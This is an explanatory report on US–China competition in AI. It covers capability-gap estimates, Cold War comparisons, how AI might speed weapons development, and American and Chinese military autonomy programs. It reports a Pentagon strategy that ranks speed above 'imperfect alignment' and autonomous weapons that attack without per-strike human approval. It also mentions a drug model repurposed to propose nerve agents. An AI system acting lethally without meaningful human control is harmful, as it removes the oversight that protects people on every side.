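# Great-Power Rivalry over AI-Driven Military and Scientific Advances

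## The rivals and the comparison with the Cold War

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of military and economic power. Researchers at the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *Two Loops* (2026) that the contest will shape the global balance of power for decades. Commentators often compare it with the Cold War, the hostile but mostly indirect struggle between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1940s to 1991. Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer popularized the phrase "AI Cold War" in a 2018 *Wired* article that warned the US government against fighting one.

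### What the companies build

A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pre-training, computers go through a large share of the text on the internet, predicting each next fragment and adjusting the weights slightly after each error. In post-training, developers give the model tasks such as repairing a program or solving an equation, and strengthen the behavior that led to success. Both stages use compute, the computing power of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Post-training took about 5% of the combined compute of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and is projected to take 55% by late 2026, according to SemiAnalysis estimates cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

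A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The ability to build one has depended heavily on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The leading American companies mostly keep their model weights secret and sell access over the internet, while leading Chinese developers often publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

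With a goal and access to a computer, a model can work as an agent. It writes a command, reads the result, decides on the next step, and can go on like this for hours. One yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For software work that length doubles about every four months, by the reckoning of the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

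Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. Neither term has an agreed test. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) notes that the White House uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, which blurs the term's meaning.

### Who holds the technology

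The strongest public models in late 2026 come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China instead has a changing group of dozens of AI developers, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). The ones that recur below are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu, maker of GLM) and Alibaba (maker of Qwen). Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed private total for China. These figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, as reported in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, and probably omit a good deal of Chinese state-backed funding.

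Other firms supply the compute. The American company Nvidia designs the chips that developers most want, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the big data centers and rent them out. The American and Chinese governments fund, buy, test and restrict the technology, but neither builds the leading models itself. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022.

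### How far apart the models stand

Until mid-2026, American policymakers were reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On July 16, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the top American model on sale, on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). By late November the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed the composition of its index in the meantime, so the two gaps are not directly comparable, but better American models account for part of the change.

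Estimates in months also disagree, and they use different measures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The research group Epoch AI pools many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), while its analyst Barry looked only at hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 on two indexes. An October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, summarized in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, used a single benchmark, LiveBench.

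| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since 2023, on the ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026, CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | The same model, DeepSeek's own reported results | About 2 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, preliminary ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
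| Barry | GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Mint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LiveBench | 3% of the score |

The choice of questions explains the widest disagreement. On a 2024 mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% in CAISI's tests. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model toward public questions, deliberately or not, and older contests have become too easy to separate strong models. A 3% difference in score can therefore correspond to a lag of many months. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, none of them on hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then tested the model on 41 software flaws. Kimi K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result,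 while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

CAISI is part of the US government, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* raised the possibility that it had a political agenda. The article noted that Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap between US and Chinese models, while CAISI showed a widening one. CAISI did commit to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, which rules out one source of bias, choosing benchmarks to fit the results.

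To convert scores into a lag in months, CAISI borrows a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Analysts estimate all the abilities together, then find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. Epoch's index uses the same idea. Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand, and by scaling01's count 58% of the weight falls on agent and short coding tasks. Kimi K3 is strong at those tasks, so its lag is six weeks on that index and about five months on Epoch's.

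Projections put Chinese developers further behind American ones than comparisons of past models do. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that the fastest-improving Chinese developers would need nearly nine months from that date to match it. Public tests also exclude models that companies have not released. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months, so the American companies very likely have far better models in-house.

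Most broad measures up to the summer of 2026 fit a lag of four to eight months, and the private gap is probably longer. The autumn's American releases seem to have widened the gap. However, the nine-month figure Tom's Hardware gave in November is a projection based on tighter chip rules and defenses against copying rather than a measurement.

### What happened between 1945 and 1991

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country that had one for four years. This monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project.

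In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. The satellite was harmless and about the size of a beach ball, but the rocket that carried it could also carry a warhead to an American city. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had approved money for science teaching.

Sputnik also strengthened the belief that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon suggested otherwise, and in September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had. By then, Kennedy had sped up the American missile program.

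In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for thirteen days the two countries stood close to nuclear war. Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis American warships forced Soviet submarines to the surface, and American officials learned only decades later that those submarines had carried nuclear torpedoes.

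The fright helped produce agreements. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. In 1972 they capped missile launchers and restricted missile defenses, limits each could verify by counting silos from orbit. A 1987 treaty scrapped a whole class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases, and in 1991 the two sides agreed to cut their long-range arsenals.

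### Where the comparison fits

As in the Cold War, two countries stand well ahead of the rest, this time the United States and China. scaling01 judges that Europe has money and talent but has shown little interest in competing seriously. The two leading countries are suspicious of each other. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally, and that Beijing has voiced concern that Anthropic's Mythos could serve as a cyber weapon against China. Prestige matters too, and in September 2026 President Trump declared that "whoever wins AI, wins."

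The clearest parallel to the 1957 Sputnik launch came in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones while apparently using a small fraction of the compute. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder compare this with the reaction of Xinhua, China's state news agency, which celebrated a sudden arrival that had put China ahead. On Epoch AI's index, however, no Chinese model has led at any point since 2023. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had trained R1 on Nvidia's own H800s, lower-specification chips made for sale in China.

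Liu and Widder think officials help create the race by using talk of it to justify spending and restrictions, then citing the results as proof that it exists. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, thinks the situation is closer to the missile gap. Benchmarks keep showing China behind, yet Americans keep finding reasons to expect it to win, such as its electricity, engineers or data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot make up for a lack of chips. The comparison with the missile gap is imperfect because analysts in 1960 had the wrong country ahead, whereas today's dispute is mostly over the size of an American lead. Benchmarks also do not measure the advantage that comes from having cheap models in wide use.

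### Where the comparison does not fit

The American government owned the atomic bomb from the start, but the frontier AI models belong to companies with customers, shareholders and views of their own. Their executives can decide how fast to develop the models, whereas no manager of a weapons plant in 1950 could have set the pace of the bomb program. In October 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow the company's development of its most advanced models and called for more regulation. Trump rejected the proposed rules and dismissed the warnings of existential danger as "a hoax", The Straits Times reported.

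The United States and the Soviet Union traded little with each other. By contrast, Chinese AI developers still want American chips, while China controls roughly 80% of several critical layers of the supply chain for humanoid robots, including rare-earth magnets, and used its hold on minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute. The two countries also share researchers. According to figures Qian cites, people of Chinese origin made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at an American institution in 2025.

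AI also spreads more easily than nuclear weapons. A nuclear program needs large plants to make its fuel, but a model's weights are a file that can be copied. A developer cannot recall weights once it has published them, which is why UK AISI describes the open release of a dangerous model as a persistent and irreversible risk. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a shortcut known as distillation. The US government accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, and the Chinese government calls the charge unfounded. However, a country that obtains a model still needs chips to run it, and the number of chips limits how many copies it can run at once.

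Finally, a bomb test either succeeds or fails, and others can detect it. In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up fallout from the Soviet explosion, and within weeks President Truman told the public. AI has had no equivalent event. New models arrive every few weeks or months, each somewhat better than the last at some things, and competent analysts assessing Kimi K3 in the same week could disagree about whether it was six weeks or five months behind.

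## How faster science could shift military power

A country with better AI models gains military strength only if it can turn what they produce into weapons and train people to use them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute CNAS, applies this even to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A state that built AGI would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and could sometimes fail to turn it into power. The effect of faster science on the military balance between the United States and China therefore depends on how many of the steps from a discovery to a weapon in service AI can speed up.

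### From a discovery to a usable weapon

In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, US Navy officer Sean Lavelle describes how new military technology usually develops. Combat experience suggests an idea, scientists work out the underlying science, engineers design and build a prototype, testers try it out, and factories mass-produce it. Lavelle considers human intelligence the scarcest input at every step today. If AI made intelligence abundant, the scarce inputs would be laboratories, test ranges, factories and battlefield data.

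AI can generate ideas for new military technology very quickly. For a heat-resistant coating that would let a missile fly faster, for example, a model can search the published literature and suggest thousands of candidate compounds in a day. In 2022 researchers at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals changed a drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers made none of them. Models are less able to identify which problem needs solving, because that information often comes from the field. Lavelle gives the example of the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War, which succeeded only after pilots reported its poor range and altitude performance and engineers gave it a different engine.

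Design and simulation also suit AI. Agents can draft drawings, write control software and compare many variants at once. They can train a fast approximation on the results of slow physics calculations, then use it to screen designs in seconds. This works best where engineers already have good measurements. There are few measurements of a new compound, so simulating its behavior involves some guesswork.

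Physical testing is harder to speed up than computer prediction. AI can pick the most informative experiment, run the instruments and analyze the data, but it can't shorten a test that requires heating a part for 1,000 hours. Materials science shows the difference. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that a model had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, working from similar computer predictions, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days, but other chemists disputed that any of them were new.

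Then a company has to mass-produce the missile. AI can plan an assembly line and spot defects, but the company still has to build the plant, buy machine tools, secure raw materials and hire skilled workers. General-purpose robots remain clumsy at much of this work. Finally, troops have to learn to use the weapon. Simulators and AI tutors can shorten individual lessons, but a unit still has to practice with the real equipment, and its commanders have to rewrite their plans around it.

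### Evidence of acceleration so far

The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which had been open for about 90 years, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The problem is whether, under the equations of fluid flow, a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speeds. OpenAI has also announced advances on long-standing problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires.

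AI's progress in mathematics is a poor guide to the pace of weapons development. AI should advance faster in mathematics than in almost any other field, because the work needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Mathematical results also don't always have practical uses. Aircraft designers use the Navier–Stokes equations, but a proof about an extreme case does not help them design a better wing. Cryptography is a partial exception, because armed forces rely on encryption and a new way of breaking a cipher would not require manufacturing.

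AI research itself offers better measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks the tasks that the company's researchers give to agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed unaided rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The company cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

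Humans still supplied most of the important ideas. The pre-training researchers behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every core idea to people, Infobae reports. Those behind GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI found in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

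Agents did worse on a more demanding test. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team centered at Princeton University gave agents six days and thousands of dollars in computing credit to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed impressive directions but dropped them based on poor data, and both spent less than half of their budget. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since August. Still, the test measures judgment over several days, which short tasks with a clear answer do not measure.

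Automated AI research matters to the rivalry because better models could help build still better ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and give every other science stronger tools sooner. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. However, it expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottleneck as agents take over the rest, and it names computing power as another limit. OpenAI's researchers are running more experiments, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* cautions that experiment counts do not establish that science is moving faster.

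### Government programs

The US government is trying to bring the same tools to the laboratory sciences. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department has 17 national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. According to Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the mission draws on about 40,000 of the department's scientists, engineers and technical staff. They are building a platform that connects supercomputers, AI models, data and scientific instruments. AI agents on the platform would propose hypotheses, design experiments, run simulations and analyze the results.

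The Genesis Mission's civilian and military aims have overlapped from the start. Its 26 official challenges include delivering fusion energy sooner and safeguarding nuclear materials, according to IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, handles classified AI development. Its head, Brandon Williams, described the mission as "turning science and innovation into security", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* (2025). Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the partners, so models built for commercial customers are entering the laboratories that maintain the nuclear arsenal.

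Expectations for the Genesis Mission differ widely. Its director, Darío Gil, has predicted that AI will accelerate research a hundredfold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, or about 7% a year, according to Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). By October 2026, the mission's first-year total was 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The number of projects doesn't measure whether research is speeding up at either rate, and IFP urges Congress to demand clearer goals.

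China has programs with similar aims. In March 2023 its science ministry and its National Natural Science Foundation began an "AI for Science" program that covers fields including drug development, genetics and new materials. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 put science first among six areas for applying AI. CNAS finds that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing, but Chinese developers do not organize their work around it as Silicon Valley does. AI can be useful in laboratories and factories without being AGI, so this difference is weak evidence of how quickly China could turn AI into weapons.

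Neither the United States nor China can easily tell what the other's research programs are for. China's policy of military-civil fusion directs civilian science and industry to serve the armed forces as well. The National Ignition Facility in California studies nuclear fusion both as a possible source of energy and to maintain warheads without test explosions. An AI system that improved the facility's experiments would serve both purposes.

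### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. In that version, the first atomic test comes around 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

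Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking that AI systems can do is growing hundreds of times faster, as the number of chips increases and algorithms improve. AI now contributes a small part of total research effort, but once it contributes about as much as all human researchers, the total will start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

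More effort does not bring progress in proportion, because researchers duplicate each other's work and because the easy ideas go first. To allow for both, they use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. In the model, λ is 0.75, so doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by about 68%. β is 2.4, which makes each advance harder than the last. A tenfold jump in the rate of progress then requires about 21.5 times as much effort. Sustaining that rate for ten years as ideas get harder to find also requires effort to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29, for a total increase of roughly 620 times. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year, reaching about 1,000 times its initial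 level after a decade.

The paper then multiplies the requirement by another ten to account for delays from physical experiments, which raises it to 10,000. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year after it matches the human total, or about 10 million times in ten years. A later passage gives ten billion for the same scenario, but even the smaller number is far above the requirement.

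The argument is weakest on how far thinking can replace experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the rest, and that investors would pay for more laboratories. In their equation, extra thinking always helps, even if the number of laboratories never grows. In a footnote, they try a different equation, in which researchers run out of work that can be done in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must be done in sequence. Multiplying research effort by ten million then yields growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that the case no longer seems clear, especially since this equation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

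Their century of progress is also an average across fields. They point out that it could happen with no advance in medicine or particle physics if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. Military power depends on particular technologies, such as quieter submarines, which a hundred years of progress in mathematics alone would not produce.

Many AI researchers nevertheless take a speed-up of this size seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of the participants gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

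### Factories, procurement and habit

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that brilliant ideas would change armies quickly. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he imagines an AGI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Someone would still have to set up factories and production processes, which would involve "a thousand tiny policy decisions", and making the swarms part of an army would take thousands more. The people who make these decisions want different things and keep information to themselves, and Fearon sees hard limits on how well any system, however intelligent, can combine their knowledge and wishes into joint action.

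Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at CNAS, blames the Pentagon's slow adoption of military AI on bureaucracy, slow purchasing and cultures that resist uncomfortable change, rather than on ethical rules (Scharre, 2026). Lockheed Martin, for example, won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015.

The atomic bomb, the usual example of science transforming war, also shows how much a new weapon can depend on industrial production. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for more than 80%. If an AI had given the physicists a finished design in 1942, most of the spending and much of the wait would have remained.

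That project also shows how fast a frightened government can build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects that total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of the barriers to military AI, through streamlined reviews, more research and support at every rank. Some technical and industrial limits would remain because even abundant money cannot remove them quickly. But part of the delay comes from policy, which a government that feared defeat could change.

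Militaries already adopt software much faster than hardware. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026) reports that the Pentagon launched its internal AI platform 54 days after being ordered to. About six months later, the platform had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the defense workforce. This suggests that a military bureaucracy can sometimes adopt a new tool within months, though an office assistant doesn't need the testing and manufacturing that new weapons do.

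MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could eventually remove the factory bottleneck too. Robots could build the factories that make more robots, so a shortage of human workers would no longer limit output. In one of their illustrations, an automated factory can build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of all such factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. They say growth would start relatively gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots. The process would favor whichever country could expand its industry fastest, and China already dominates much of the supply chain for humanoid robots.

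### Putting numbers on the bottleneck

A formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how much a bottleneck matters:

speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of a program's original duration that AI accelerates, and s is the factor by which AI accelerates it. A weapons program might take ten years without AI, and AI might do its part ten times faster (s = 10). If p = 0.3, seven years of work are unchanged and the other three shrink to 0.3, so the program takes 7.3 years, a speed-up of about 1.4. If p = 0.7, three years are unchanged and the other seven shrink to 0.7, so the program takes 3.7 years, a speed-up of about 2.7.

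The table gives the length in years of the same program for other values.

| Share accelerated (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 6.5 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

If AI can speed up 30% of the work in a ten-year weapons program, AI that does that work a hundred times faster instead of ten times saves only about three more months. Raising the share from 30% to 70% saves 3.6 years, even if the AI remains only ten times faster. Beyond a certain point, then, a country gains more from automated laboratories, flexible factories and quicker procurement than from a better model. A rival with somewhat weaker models could field a weapon first if it can use AI to speed up more of the work.

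The value of p depends heavily on the weapon. It is close to 1 for the code used in a cyberattack, lower for a cheap drone, and lower again for a submarine. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another and that AI doesn't change how long the other steps take. But programs can overlap steps, as the Manhattan Project did when it built its plants before physicists had settled the bomb's design. AI can also slow other steps. If it leads to ten times as many prototypes being sent to the same test range, they will have to wait to be tested.

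### Why uncertainty about p can alarm a rival

Suppose one country starts a ten-year program for a new missile, and its rival needs six years to build a defense. If p is 0.3, the missile arrives after 7.3 years, and the rival can wait more than a year before it responds. If p is 0.7, the missile arrives after 3.7 years, and the defense comes 2.3 years too late even if the rival starts on the same day. A rival that considers the two values equally likely expects the missile in 5.5 years, before its defense is ready. The cautious choice is to start immediately, even though AI may save the first country only 2.7 years.

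Outsiders can form a rough idea of s from public models and from company reports such as OpenAI's. They know much less about p because it depends on test schedules, factory capacity and how quickly officials approve a design, and armed forces keep much of this secret. During the Cold War, governments could count missile silos in satellite photographs, but they can't use photographs to tell how much of a design office's work agents have taken over. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that AI in general is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach different conclusions about which is stronger.

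A country could not easily calm its rival, because showing that p was low would mean revealing where its programs get stuck and how little its factories can produce, which is just what an enemy would like to know. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon, therefore sees more danger in a long period of uncertainty before AGI than in AGI's arrival. Similar uncertainty lay behind fears of a missile gap in 1960.

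The country with the program does not know p for certain either. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that technical superiority seldom carries over neatly into war, and that systems that do well in controlled conditions often fail against an enemy who adapts. A government may therefore spend heavily on an advantage it never gets, while its rival prepares for the program to succeed.

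## What armed forces are building, and whether it is an arms race

The American and Chinese armed forces both want AI in every part of their work. So far they have mostly bought software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets, and drones that can do part of a mission without a pilot. Many of the more ambitious systems exist only in plans and budget requests.

### American plans

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for turning the American military into an "AI-first" force. He set up seven projects with short deadlines. One, Swarm Forge, pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents that help plan campaigns and manage battles. Hegseth also wanted the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He called military AI a race in which "speed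 wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Lawfare. Alignment here means that an AI system does what its operators intend.

In June President Trump told the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, and ordered a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Once switched on, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself. The existing directive, from 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that does not require a person to approve each strike.

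Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, which would bring the services' scattered drone programs under one four-star commander. The officials preparing the command plan to name a commander by January 7 and begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The president can create such a command under existing law, but the command may need a new law to control its own budget and purchases, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with weaker purchasing powers. Support in Congress as a whole looked doubtful in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As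 NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The US Army has ordered the creation of its own command for autonomous systems. It wants to field autonomous artillery and rocket launchers, combat vehicles, supply boats and machines that clear minefields by fiscal year 2028, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Each type of machine tends to come with its own controls, so the Pentagon is running a prize competition, worth up to $100 million, for software that lets one operator give orders to a mixed fleet in plain language. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators test each entry live and drop companies that fail a round.

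### How much of the money is real

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for drones and other unmanned systems under its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that this figure covers all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, so some of it is existing spending under a new heading. That partly explains why the request is more than 200 times the $225.9 million the office received the year before. Officials indicated to DefenseScoop (2026) that the drone money would go to existing systems and technologies.

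Only a small part of the request is for making the machines more intelligent. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* lists $4.5 billion, or about 8%, for "collaborative autonomy", meaning software that lets machines work together. It lists larger amounts for unmanned systems ($16.9 billion), defenses against enemy drones ($14.4 billion), and moving supplies under attack ($13.5 billion). The Pentagon also wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That amount probably overlaps with the $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing described in Edwards (2026), *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*.

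| Item | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Warfare Group, fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | Funded |
| All unmanned systems, fiscal 2027 request | $53.6 billion | Mostly waiting for a separate spending bill |
| Government AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 request | $46 billion | Waiting for the same bill |
| Autonomous Warfare Group, Senate committee's bill | $3 billion | Not yet law |
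| About 340,000 small drones over two years | $1 billion | Program began in December 2025 |

The separate bill would use reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The administration wants the bill to provide $350 billion for defense. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House has passed a resolution allowing $60 billion, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. By December, Defense Daily was reporting that reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has said that without the money the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones.

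A recent plan of this kind fell short. The Autonomous Warfare Group replaced an initiative called Replicator (Breaking Defense, 2026), which the Pentagon launched in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. Replicator reportedly fielded hundreds.

### What China has shown and what it has asked for

On September 3, 2025, China marked the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War with a parade in Beijing, which Xi Jinping watched with Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), displayed uncrewed aircraft designed to accompany fighter jets, large uncrewed submarines, four-legged robots and laser weapons for shooting down drones. They also displayed nuclear missiles that can be launched from land, sea and air. A parade is good evidence that a country has built a machine, but it shows little about how many the country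 has and almost nothing about how well they perform without a human operator.

Chinese strategists describe three stages of military modernization: mechanization, then "informatization" (networks and data), then "intelligentization" (AI). The aim is to find the weak points in an enemy's networks and strike them before the enemy can respond. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) looked for evidence of what this means in practice.

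The researchers collected public notices from January 2023 to December 2024 in which the PLA invited companies to bid for work. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick out more than 9,000 that related to AI. The model translated these into English, and the researchers read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text of the notices they analyzed. They concentrated on command, communications, hacking, surveillance and targeting, and left most drones and robots for later papers.

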